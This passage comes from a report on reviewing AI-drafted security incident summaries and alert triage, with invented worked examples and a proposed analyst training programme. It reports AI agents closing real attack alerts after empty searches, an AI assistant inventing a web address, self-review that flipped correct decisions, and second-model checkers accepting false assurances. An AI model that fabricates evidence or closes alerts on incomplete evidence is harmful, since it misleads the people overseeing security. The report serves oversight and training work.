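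A model can therefore help by checking whether a summary has all its required parts, pointing out conclusions without reasons, flagging claims that conflict with the ticket, and listing entries that seem to be missing from the draft. This takes little time or money. Okada and colleagues' method scored one report on ten items in just over three minutes for about four cents. The reviewer should make a first pass alone before opening the model's results, so that the results don't narrow the search.

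The model can't establish that a ticket entry is true or supply a fact that nobody wrote down. It also can't show that a draft is free of problems, because even the better of the two listing methods missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions. The search for an account like Brandt's is still needed when the model finds nothing wrong.

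## Checking a triage recommendation before acting

An incident summary describes events that the incident record should already contain. A triage recommendation can also depend on facts that nobody has collected yet, such as whether an account's owner was the person who signed in. A reviewer can therefore confirm every sentence of a recommendation against the ticket and still approve a bad decision. Like the procedure for summaries, the one below is a working proposal. How much of it a reviewer needs depends on the draft's level of risk.

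### From first judgement to confirmed effect

At levels 3 and 4, the reviewer reads the alert and the raw log lines and records a provisional judgement before opening the AI's verdict. A note such as "Probably an attack, because the device is unregistered" is enough. The reviewer should also record what would change that judgement, since this is often the next fact to look for.

The reviewer then lists the evidence behind the recommendation, with the source of each item, and separately lists the sources that could help but that the AI did not search. The best place to find both is the drafting system's record of its searches. The assistant that Banstola and colleagues built displays each query with its raw result, so an analyst can see which query produced a claim. A search that failed to run needs particular attention, because in the finished draft it can look the same as a search that found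 nothing.

The reviewer next identifies the most likely alternative explanation. This is the attack most likely to leave the same evidence if the recommendation is to close the incident, or the most likely harmless activity if the recommendation is to contain it. The reviewer then looks for one query that would return different results under the two explanations, and runs it.

Tsegai and colleagues give an example from a system of several AI agents. One agent found seven successful logins to a mail account in three minutes, all from the same internal address, and classified them as an attack with 95% confidence. A second agent pointed out that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and a third correctly closed the alert. But part of the argument for closing it was that there were no failed logins, and an intruder who already had the password wouldn't have caused any either. It would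 have been better to check whether the same machine had produced similar bursts on earlier days.

The reviewer also checks what the machine or account is for, who owns it and whether anyone had planned the activity. AI systems often can't look this up. A planned change explains an alert only if the machine, account and time all match. The reviewer should look for the change in the change calendar, not in text that an attacker could have written.

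Just before acting, the reviewer confirms that the target and the situation still match the draft. An internet address may now belong to another machine, or a colleague may already have dealt with the problem. Analysts in the study by Banstola and colleagues deleted the assistant's recommended action from 34 of 108 tickets, in two cases because the user's account was already disabled or the firewall had already dropped the traffic.

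After acting, the reviewer confirms that the action worked by checking a system other than the one that sent the command. An "isolation successful" message is weaker evidence than a firewall log showing that the machine's traffic has stopped.

### Closing, escalating and containing

Closing an alert requires evidence that the activity is harmless, such as the owner's confirmation or a matching planned change. As with "no evidence" in a summary, a lack of alarming findings isn't enough. For familiar, low-risk alerts, a good record on similar cases can serve as the evidence. Otherwise, an alert that nobody can explain should stay open or go to someone with more time or access.

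Analysts and AI systems sometimes disagree about what shows that an alert is harmless. In seven of the university tickets, the assistant called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Five of these disagreements depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation. In four cases, the address belonged to a large cloud provider and the firewall had already dropped the traffic. A clean reputation is weak evidence because anyone can rent a machine from a cloud provider. The dropped traffic is a better reason to close the alert, although it shows only that this attempt failed.

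To escalate a case, the reviewer only needs to give the reason for concern and attach the two lists, and doesn't have to finish the investigation first. An unnecessary escalation takes up a colleague's time, but it leaves systems running and the investigation open.

Before containment, the reviewer confirms the target, finds out what else will stop working, and makes sure there is a way to undo the action. Isolation in Microsoft Defender blocks a machine's outside connections except those to the security service. Microsoft limits automatic isolation to workstations and to a set period, and staff can release a machine by hand.

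Attempts to release an isolated machine can fail, though. Red Canary's support article *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* warns that the machine may lose contact with the console that staff normally use to release it. It also warns that isolating a server cuts off every virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) running on it. According to Microsoft, a device that sends all its traffic through a VPN, an encrypted link to another network, can't reach the Defender cloud service once isolated. A reviewer should therefore know a second way to reach a machine before isolating it.

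### What empty searches say about an alert

The best evidence on how AI systems wrongly close alerts comes from ALERT-BENCH, a test by Tsegai and colleagues. They replayed four days of recorded company network activity through a working monitoring system and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. An AI agent received one alert at a time and decided what to search for before closing or escalating it.

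The researchers compared five methods, all using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and the same search tools. The simplest made up to three searches and answered in one pass. Another used each result to choose the next search, and a third ran three such investigations and took a majority vote. In the last two, the agent reviewed its own decision, in one by criticising it and in the other by writing and answering questions to check it. The simplest method missed 40.4% of attacks, the fewest of the five. The method with checking questions missed the most, 70.2%, although it processed more than six times as much text as the simplest.

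Many of the missed attacks followed searches that returned nothing. When no search returned a record, four of the five methods closed at least 88% of attack alerts. The method that chose its searches one at a time closed 98.6% of these alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record.

In 1,148 investigations across the five methods, agents closed the alert without retrieving any records, and 211 of those alerts (18%) were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole sample, so finding no records gave the agents almost no evidence about whether an alert was harmless.

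This association may not be causal, because some attacks may be harder both to search for and to recognise. Retrieving records also didn't make a closure safe. Nearly two-thirds of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations in which at least one search had returned records.

The agents' decisions got worse when they reviewed their own work. Self-criticism corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, while the checking questions corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Both reviews took place in the same context, which still contained the model's earlier reasoning. In 74 of the 95 decisions that self-criticism changed, the agent had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted the old ones.

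Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to avoid these problems. One agent plans the searches and proposes a verdict. Ordinary software runs the searches and records empty results separately from failed ones. A second agent challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third makes the decision or asks for more evidence. AIDA closes an alert only when it has evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation is sufficiently complete. It made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the five earlier methods each made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one.

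AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks, while the best earlier method missed 40.4%. It sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other methods, but nearly all the additional alerts were real attacks.

The challenge and the separate decision seem to have contributed little to this drop in missed attacks. In a test on 300 of the alerts, the first agent alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, the same as the full system. The other two agents reduced false alarms from five to one. Most of the improvement in catching attacks therefore probably came from how the first agent searched and what it accepted as grounds for closing an alert, although the study doesn't separate these causes.

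The 3.1% miss rate is also less impressive because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for web server errors, and neither rule produced a harmless alert in the sample. Simply escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attacks, two fewer than AIDA, with no false alarms. Nobody would have known beforehand that this would work, but the researchers did adjust AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. A second test, with different attacks and unchanged instructions, is more reassuring. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, with two false alarms.

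No analysts took part, so the study can't show that people make the same mistakes or would benefit from the same rules. But it suggests that when an AI recommends closing an alert, the reviewer should quickly check whether its searches returned any records before reading its reasoning. Closures deserve more searching than escalations. Rereading the AI's argument without opening a new record probably adds little, and it did harm when the models did it.

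### Whether a second model can do the check

A second model would be faster and cheaper than a person. With GPT-4.1, AIDA's investigation, including the challenge and the decision, took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents per alert.

But in the main test, AIDA's deciding agent overturned 31 of the first agent's verdicts, all of them false alarms. It never caught an attack that the first agent had missed. In the second test, the first agent searched for a web path that appeared only once in an attacker's scan, so the search returned only the original alert. The other two agents had the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the alert. The challenger could not search for more.

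All of AIDA's agents used the same model, and a different model might make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on checking whether work met a list of requirements. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16% in research tasks and 21% in coding tasks. But a common error was to accept partial evidence as complete, which is also how AIDA's agents missed the web scan.

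*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is less encouraging, reporting that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the newer result, because the 2025 study mainly measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two models can fail on mostly different questions and still give the same wrong answers to the questions they both miss.

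Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested combinations of reviewers on code and documents with 150 planted errors. When the model that wrote the material and another developer's model each reviewed it once, they found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 43%. But this pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The evidence is weak because Song worked alone and could not verify many of the original model's review records.

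A second model may also trust reassuring evidence too readily. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had eleven model configurations check C and C++ code for security flaws, with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that the code contained a necessary safety check, and these lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely stated that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. In response to these notes, models often looked for the check and found it.

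One model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually detect a false assurance but often hadn't checked for one. This matters for triage because a recommendation to close an alert consists mostly of assurances, such as "the address is on the approved list".

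Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but on new code the gain was much smaller and no longer significant. Checking each claim in a separate request and then showing the model which claims the code contradicted worked better. With false assurances present, this raised one model's detection of flaws from 54% to 66%. A second model's detection rose from 78% to 84%, which was not a significant change. The method may work less well in triage, because the models already had the code that refuted the false assurances, whereas the record that would refute a false assurance about an alert may be in a log that nobody has opened.

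A second model can help by comparing each factual claim with the raw log, listing the sources the first model did not search, and suggesting other explanations. If it also classifies an alert as harmless, that result should carry little weight unless it has retrieved new evidence. For critical systems and administrators' accounts, a person still needs to run the query that settles the question and approve closing the alert.

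### A login recommended for closure

In this invented example, an alert concerns K. Adeyemi, a database administrator in Leeds. Closing it is a level 3 decision, so the reviewer first sees only the log line:

```
14:14:07 sign-in user=k.adeyemi ip=203.0.113.45
         country=Portugal device=unregistered phone_approval=yes
```

The reviewer writes, "Probably an attack. New device on an administrator's account. Proof that she is in Portugal with a new device would change my mind." Only then does the reviewer open the recommendation, which the AI wrote at 14:20:

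> Close as benign. The user's calendar shows travel in Portugal this week, the sign-in came from Portugal, and the user approved it on her phone. A search for other alerts on the account returned nothing.

The evidence is a calendar entry, a country and an approval. The AI did not check the records of Adeyemi's laptop, the changes made to her account or the databases opened with it. It searched for other alerts, but an intruder with a valid password may not set any off.

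The likeliest rival explanation is that someone has stolen her password and she approved the sign-in by mistake. An attacker who had seen her out-of-office message could have chosen an address in Portugal to look less suspicious. The reviewer therefore checks where her laptop was at the time:

```
13:02:11 connect device=LT-0417 owner=k.adeyemi network=leeds-office
14:13:52 unlock  device=LT-0417 user=k.adeyemi  network=leeds-office
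```

Someone unlocked the laptop in Leeds with Adeyemi's account 15 seconds before the sign-in from Portugal. Her phone could be using a VPN with an address in Portugal, so a harmless explanation is still possible, but the reviewer doesn't need to rule it out before escalating. First, a quick search for anything that has changed since 14:20 finds another line:

```
14:26:40 approval-method-added user=k.adeyemi ip=203.0.113.45
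```

Whoever signed in can now approve sign-ins without Adeyemi's phone, so a new password alone might not keep them out. The reviewer rejects the closure, escalates the case with all four log lines, and confirms that the responder on duty has accepted it.

The reviewer then calls Adeyemi on the number in the staff directory, since an intruder could be reading her email. She has cancelled her trip and doesn't use a VPN. She had just unlocked her laptop when the approval request appeared, and she assumed the unlock had triggered it. The responder ends the account's sessions, removes the new approval method and resets the password. The reviewer checks the sign-in log to confirm that the address in Portugal no longer has access.

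### A server recommended for isolation

The second invented example begins with a large transfer to an address that no machine in the company has contacted before:

```
21:48:10 allow src=10.20.4.17 dst=198.51.100.80 sent=6.1GB
```

The reviewer writes, "Possible data theft from 10.20.4.17. A planned transfer would change my mind." Data may still be leaving, so the reviewer asks the network team to block the outside address while the checks continue. The block takes effect at 22:08. The block is easy to reverse, and it is unlikely to disrupt anything because no other machine uses the address.

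The AI recommendation is to isolate a server called HV-02, on the grounds that it is sending company data to an unknown address. The reviewer looks up the source address in the list of the company's machines:

```
10.20.4.17 name=FS-11 type=virtual-machine host=HV-02 owner=finance-systems
HV-02      type=virtual-machine-host guests=FS-11,PAY-01,WEB-04
```

The traffic came from FS-11, the finance department's file server. FS-11 runs on HV-02, a physical machine that also runs the payroll system and the customer website. Isolating HV-02 would have cut off all three. It would also have been a level 4 action, while isolating FS-11 is level 3.

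The likeliest harmless explanation is a backup. The change calendar supports it, with an entry for moving FS-11's backups to a new provider that same night. According to the entry, however, the backup starts at 23:00 and uses an account called svc-backup. To separate the two explanations, the reviewer checks which program started the transfer:

```
21:47:58 start host=FS-11 user=svc-report program=C:\Users\Public\sync.exe
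```

Neither the time nor the account matches the planned backup. The on-call finance systems engineer doesn't recognise the program and confirms that svc-report should only produce monthly reports. Isolation is now justified, but only for FS-11.

The engineer says finance staff will lose access to shared files until the server is back, and accepts this because nobody is expected to need them before morning. If the security console loses contact with FS-11, an administrator can still open the server's screen through HV-02 and release it from isolation there. Virtual machines can change hosts and addresses, so the reviewer looks up 10.20.4.17 again, confirms that it still belongs to FS-11, and isolates the server at 22:24.

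The console reports success. In the firewall log, FS-11's attempts to reach the blocked address stop at 22:24, but a new line appears seven minutes later:

```
22:31:02 deny src=10.20.4.23 dst=198.51.100.80
```

The isolation has worked, but a second machine is now trying to reach the same address. The reviewer escalates at once and starts checking what 10.20.4.23 is.

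## What reviewers must be able to do and how to train them

The reviewer who stopped K. Adeyemi's alert from being closed knew that the company kept records of her laptop's location and noticed that the AI had not searched them. Someone who didn't know about those records could have followed the same procedure and closed the alert. The checks therefore depend on the reviewer's ability, which a team can test by watching people work. Asking reviewers how confident they feel is no substitute, since the people who researched GPT-4's wrong answers grew more confident in them.

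| Ability | Observable test |
|---|---|
| Investigate the case without AI | Given an alert and raw logs but no draft, reaches the right decision and points to the log lines that justify it |
| Trace a claim to its source | Given ten claims from a draft, opens the original entry for each and identifies those that have none |
| Know the tool's usual failures and blind spots | Before opening a draft, lists the logs the tool can't search and predicts where the draft is most likely to be wrong |
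| Match doubt to risk | Estimates how likely each of 20 drafts is to be wrong, and chooses a level of checking for each |
| Reject a draft under pressure | When a senior colleague asks for a signature before the deciding check is done, withholds it and says what is missing |

The other abilities depend heavily on being able to investigate without AI. An analyst who has never had to search for the cause of an alert is unlikely to know which log would show it. A test of this ability should use a closed case with a known outcome and logs that include plenty of irrelevant activity. A correct decision counts only if the analyst can justify it, because someone who calls every alert an attack will be right about the real attacks.

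The tracing test should include at least one claim with no source, like the web address that an AI assistant invented in the university SOC. Another claim should resemble a real entry but have the wrong actor or time. Reviewers who expect every claim to have a source may settle for the nearest match.

Reviewers need to know the tool's limits at their own company, for example that it has no access to the VPN logs, or that it shows a failed search as one that found no results. Facts like these help them decide where to look, while a general warning that language models can hallucinate doesn't, because it applies to every draft. This knowledge goes out of date when the vendor changes the model or the team connects a new log.

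To decide how closely to check a draft, reviewers must judge how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. If a reviewer gives each of ten drafts a 20% chance of being wrong, about two should turn out to be wrong. If six are wrong, the reviewer trusts the tool too much, although ten drafts are too few to measure this precisely. Reviewers must also recognise that a recommendation to close an alert on an administrator's account needs a full check even if it is very likely to be right, because an error could do so much harm.

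The pressure test is a role-play in which the shift lead might say that a customer is waiting and that the AI has been right all week. When a check is missing, the reviewer passes by withholding the signature, naming the check and saying how long it will take. Some rounds should include sufficient evidence, so that a reviewer who refuses everything fails.

### Authority and time

A reviewer with all five abilities also needs the access and authority to use them. Tracing a claim requires permission to open the original logs, which may belong to another team. The reviewer must also be allowed to hold a containment action, reopen a closed alert and wake a system's owner at night. If a shift lead can overrule a rejection, the shift lead should sign the draft and take responsibility for it.

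A reasoned rejection should not count against the reviewer if the draft turns out to be correct. Otherwise reviewers soon learn that approving drafts is safer for them, whatever they learned in training.

Managers can calculate whether reviewers have enough time. A reviewer who signs 200 summaries in an eight-hour shift has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each, without a break. If a full check takes 20 minutes, the reviewer can complete at most 24 in that shift. A manager who assigns more is accepting that some summaries will go out without a full check, and should choose which ones instead of leaving that choice to a tired reviewer.

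### The training that teams have now

In Bromiley's SANS survey, 73% of respondents said AI had changed their team's training requirements, up from 51% in 2025. The share who said their organisation had a programme to prepare staff for AI-driven security rose much less, from 58% to 64%.

The programmes most often involve partnerships with universities and online platforms (56%), mentoring (47%) and efforts to make the organisation more adaptable (45%). Bromiley says they emphasise access to learning more than a curriculum based on operational needs. It is unclear from these categories whether anyone checks that staff can find a mistake in a draft.

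SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), a separate survey of 947 managers and human resources staff, gives a less favourable picture. In it, 54% said their organisation had AI governance policies, but only 38% said it provided comprehensive AI security training. The 38% and the 64% come from different questions, so they don't conflict. Workload was the main barrier to training for 60% of organisations. SANS sells security courses and certificates, so it benefits from reports of a skills shortage, but lack of time is a believable complaint from teams with a queue of alerts.

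Bromiley, an experienced incident response instructor, thinks classes can teach how tools fail but not calibration. He told Help Net Security that good training can still speed up the practice calibration requires by moving it to a place "where being wrong is cheap". Experiments in other fields support part of this opinion.

### Warnings compared with experience of failure

The most useful experiment comes from industrial process control. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared trainees who had experienced an automated system's failures with trainees who had only heard about them. The 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers later excluded, operated a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. They could check the diagnosis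 by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows, much as an analyst can open the logs behind a draft.

All the students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. In a second session they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter gave these students feedback after each 20-minute practice unit to make sure they noticed.

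A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid worked correctly on the first nine, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| Failure of the aid during the test | Participants only warned | Participants who had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 80% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
| Second missed alarm | 22% overlooked the fault | 18% overlooked it |
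| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

The warning alone did little to protect people from the first missed alarm. By the second, participants who had only been warned did almost as well as the others, probably because they had now experienced a failure. Those who had practised with missed alarms also checked the system more often when the aid reported no problem, opening 19 readings a minute compared with 14.

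This practice didn't help with the wrong diagnosis. The aid's diagnoses had always been correct during training, and both groups checked them equally often, opening about 60% of the relevant readings. An earlier experiment by the same research team found the reverse. Trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid reported no problem.

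An AI draft can leave out a fact, which resembles a missed alarm, or name the wrong cause, which resembles a wrong diagnosis. Training reviewers to spot invented facts may leave them just as likely to overlook omissions. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the automation performs.

About a fifth of the participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it but misjudged the evidence. A trainer who only records whether a reviewer opened the right log would miss this problem, so feedback also has to cover what the log meant.

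Each percentage for missed alarms in the experiment rests on about ten people. The test came on the same day as the training with the aid, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts for months. The participants were students, and the aid was not a language model.

### Trained and experienced people still follow wrong advice

A broader review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects beginners and experts alike and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The experiment with missed alarms is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because 18% of the trained group still overlooked each fault. Training can still be worthwhile, but a team shouldn't use it as a reason to remove other safeguards, such as hiding the AI's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

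*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that used AI closer to current tools. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw a version in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

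Three doctors scored the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Physicians with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

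These averages probably understate the damage from a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases in which both groups received the original advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have read the errors.

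The trial did not test whether the AI literacy course helped. Every participant had taken it, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done. The trial does show that a serious problem remained after 20 hours of training, so a certificate from such a course is weak evidence that someone can catch a wrong draft.

Experience in the underlying work gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82%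 to 46% among very experienced ones.

The three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a test without wrong suggestions would not have revealed the difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a much stronger protective effect from more advanced training, with odds of automation bias about 91% lower. But the study included only 20 trainee radiologists and used written cases, and the paper calls for larger studies to confirm the result.

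None of these training experiments involved security reviewers. Microsoft's phishing trial, in which the least experienced analysts did slightly better than others, did not compare training methods. The case for practising with seeded errors in a SOC therefore rests on evidence from other fields and on Bromiley's experience.

### Whether routine AI use weakens skills

Bromiley quotes a SANS survey respondent who treated AI as a "digital intern" and warned that without practice, "when the AI fails, we'll lack the skills to address the security issues". The best evidence on whether people lose skills this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can highlight possible polyps on the screen.

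*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists. Before AI became part of their routine, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without it. After they had been using AI regularly, the rate in colonoscopies done without it was 22.4%. The drop is worrying, but the study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods might explain part of it.

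A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such drop. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

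| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100–1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, there was almost no gain over the start once the analysis accounted for who did each colonoscopy (an odds ratio of 1.03, where 1 means no change). The unadjusted figure was still higher than at the start, but the three endoscopists who had found polyps most often at the start did a much larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The researchers had expected the benefit to last.

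None of the changes in the experienced group was statistically significant, but the study is too small to rule out skill loss. Based on a rough calculation from its confidence intervals, either group could have had a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six-point fall that Budzyń and colleagues reported. Also, three of the seven less experienced endoscopists did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

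Skill loss after routine AI use is a reasonable concern but has not been established. It could be worse in a SOC than in endoscopy. An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and watches the screen throughout the procedure, whereas an analyst who receives a finished draft may stop searching logs altogether. A team can check for skill loss with little effort by testing its analysts on a few cases without AI before it introduces a drafting tool, and on similar cases every few months afterwards.

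### A proposed training programme

The programme below is a proposal. The experiments support practice by hand, exposure to several kinds of failure, and feedback. They don't establish how many hours or cases a reviewer needs, so the figures given are judgements, and a team should adjust them as it learns.

| Part | Time | Material | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided cases | 8 hours | 12 closed cases with raw logs and no AI | Correct, justified decisions in at least 5 of the last 6 |
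| How this tool fails | 2 hours | The team's past wrong drafts and a list of logs the tool can't search | Names the missing sources for 5 new alerts |
| Drafts with seeded errors | 8 hours | 40 drafts, half containing an error, with feedback after each | Practice only |
| Timed drills | 2 hours | 6 drills of 20 minutes | No signature before the deciding check, and no needless delay after it |
| Supervised parallel running | 10 hours | 30 live alerts | No unsafe decision in the last 20 |
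| Final test | 8 hours | 40 new drafts, half containing an error | Catches at least 16 of the 20 wrong drafts and rejects no more than 2 of the 20 correct ones |

The total is 38 hours, or a little over six hours a week for six weeks. Until trainees pass, they can check drafts, but a qualified reviewer signs them.

Trainees start with unaided cases, as the students who learned to repair the simulated spacecraft did. The 12 cases should include both attacks and harmless alerts, and cover the log sources the team uses most. Trainees write a short summary of each case, so they also learn how hard it is to state the cause and impact correctly.

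The practice drafts should contain 20 errors, five each of wrong benign verdicts, wrong malicious verdicts, false statements in summaries, and omissions. The errors should resemble the tool's real ones, because artificial errors such as a misspelled server name are too easy to find. Trainers should plant the errors in copies of closed tickets, clearly separate from the live system, so that nobody acts on them by mistake.

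After each draft, the trainer shows the trainee the log entry that exposes the error and asks which check would have found it. If the trainee opened that entry and accepted the draft anyway, the two discuss what the entry meant. Before seeing the answer, trainees should also record how likely they think the draft is to be wrong. After 40 drafts, they can compare their estimates with the results, which gives them some practice in calibration.

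Timed drills add the pressure of a live incident. In one drill, the AI might recommend isolating a server while data appears to be leaving the company, and the trainee has a few minutes to confirm that it is the right server. In another, a colleague plays an impatient executive who wants to announce that no customer data was stolen, although nobody has searched the relevant log. At least two of the six drills should use a correct draft with enough evidence to approve it.

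During parallel running, the trainee and the AI assess the same live alert separately. The trainee sees the AI's draft only after a supervisor has compared the two results and signed off. This shows the trainee how the tool performs on the team's real work, where errors are much rarer than in the exercises. Bromiley reports that 41% of practitioners already run AI analyses in parallel with traditional systems to validate them, so some teams could add trainees to an existing process.

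The final test also has an unrealistically high share of wrong drafts, because a realistic share would make it too long. If one draft in ten were wrong, a trainee would have to review 200 drafts to encounter 20 errors, which would take 40 hours at 12 minutes each. The test includes correct drafts so that trainees can't pass by flagging everything. Trainees should also catch at least three of the five errors of each kind, because otherwise someone who can't spot omissions could still get a good overall score.

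A reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average has about a 5% chance of finding at least 16 out of 20, while one who catches 90% has about a 96% chance. A reviewer who catches 80% would reach 16 only about 63% of the time, so a trainee who narrowly fails should get a second attempt with new drafts.

This standard is demanding. The control group in Microsoft's trial had a similar catch rate, but its false alarm rate was 35%, far above the 10% allowed here, though those analysts spent about two minutes on each email and trainees would have 12 minutes for each draft. The team should first give the test to two or three analysts whose work it trusts. If they fail, the cases or the pass mark probably need changing.

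Reviewers could take a four-hour refresher every three months, with three unaided cases and ten drafts to check, five of them wrong. They should also take one after a long absence or a major change to the tool. The three-month interval is a guess, since the spacecraft experiment tested people only on the day of training. If reviewers do as well after three months as they did in the final test, the team can try a longer interval.

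Many teams will struggle to find 38 hours, although the ten hours of parallel running are not entirely extra because they take place during live work. A team that can spare only one day could use four unaided cases and 20 drafts with feedback, which would take about six hours and 40 minutes. Reviewers with only this shorter training should sign nothing beyond key-fact checks on ordinary machines.

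### How juniors gain skill when AI handles routine cases

New analysts have traditionally learned to recognise when something is wrong by working through simple alerts, where they see what an ordinary software update or failed login looks like. If AI closes those alerts, new analysts may see only the difficult cases, without having learned what normal activity looks like on the company's network.

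Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem in industrial control. The more advanced an automated system is, the more important the human operator's contribution may become, because people still have to supervise and adjust it. A SOC that automates its easy alerts likewise needs its analysts for the cases the system handles badly, and those are hard cases for a beginner to learn from.

In the SANS survey, 74% of organisations said AI was affecting the size or structure of their security teams. Only 16% reported fewer staff overall, but among organisations with role changes, 32% had reduced SOC and security analyst positions and 22% had reduced incident responder positions. SANS chief executive James Lyne warned that the profession will later lack senior experts if too few people learn the basics now.

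Working with AI may not be enough to teach those basics. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists detected more polyps while the software was on, but Pedersen and colleagues found no clear improvement once it was off. A manager who watches a junior close tickets quickly with an AI assistant could mistake the tool's performance for the junior's.

One solution is to have juniors judge the random sample of low-risk alerts without seeing the AI's verdicts, which the team already needs someone to do. At the reading speed of the control group in Microsoft's trial, 100 reported emails would take about four hours. An experienced analyst would have to settle every case where the junior and the AI disagree and check some where they agree, because a junior's mistakes could otherwise distort the team's estimate of the tool's error rate.

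Juniors also need to practice complete investigations. A team could assign each of them one ordinary alert per shift to investigate with the AI turned off, from the first log line to the closing summary, then let them compare their work with the AI's draft. Someone else should take over if the alert turns out to be urgent. The exercise slows the queue a little, so a manager who counts only closed tickets will be tempted to cancel it.

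Mentors can then teach from the differences between the two versions. If the junior missed an account that the AI found, the mentor can explain the search that would have revealed it. If the AI missed one that the junior found, the case can go into the next training set as a real example of what the tool misses. SANS recommends structured mentoring and job rotation for entry-level staff who will work with AI tools, but gives no evidence of how well either works.

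### Legal duties and workforce frameworks

The European Union's AI Act has a general rule on AI literacy and stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 4, which began to apply on 2 February 2025, requires companies that provide or use AI systems to do what they can to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. These measures should take account of people's knowledge and training and how they will use the system. The original article doesn't require a set number of training hours or a certificate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on governments to encourage AI literacy, so companies should check the wording as amended in 2026.

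Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendments moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

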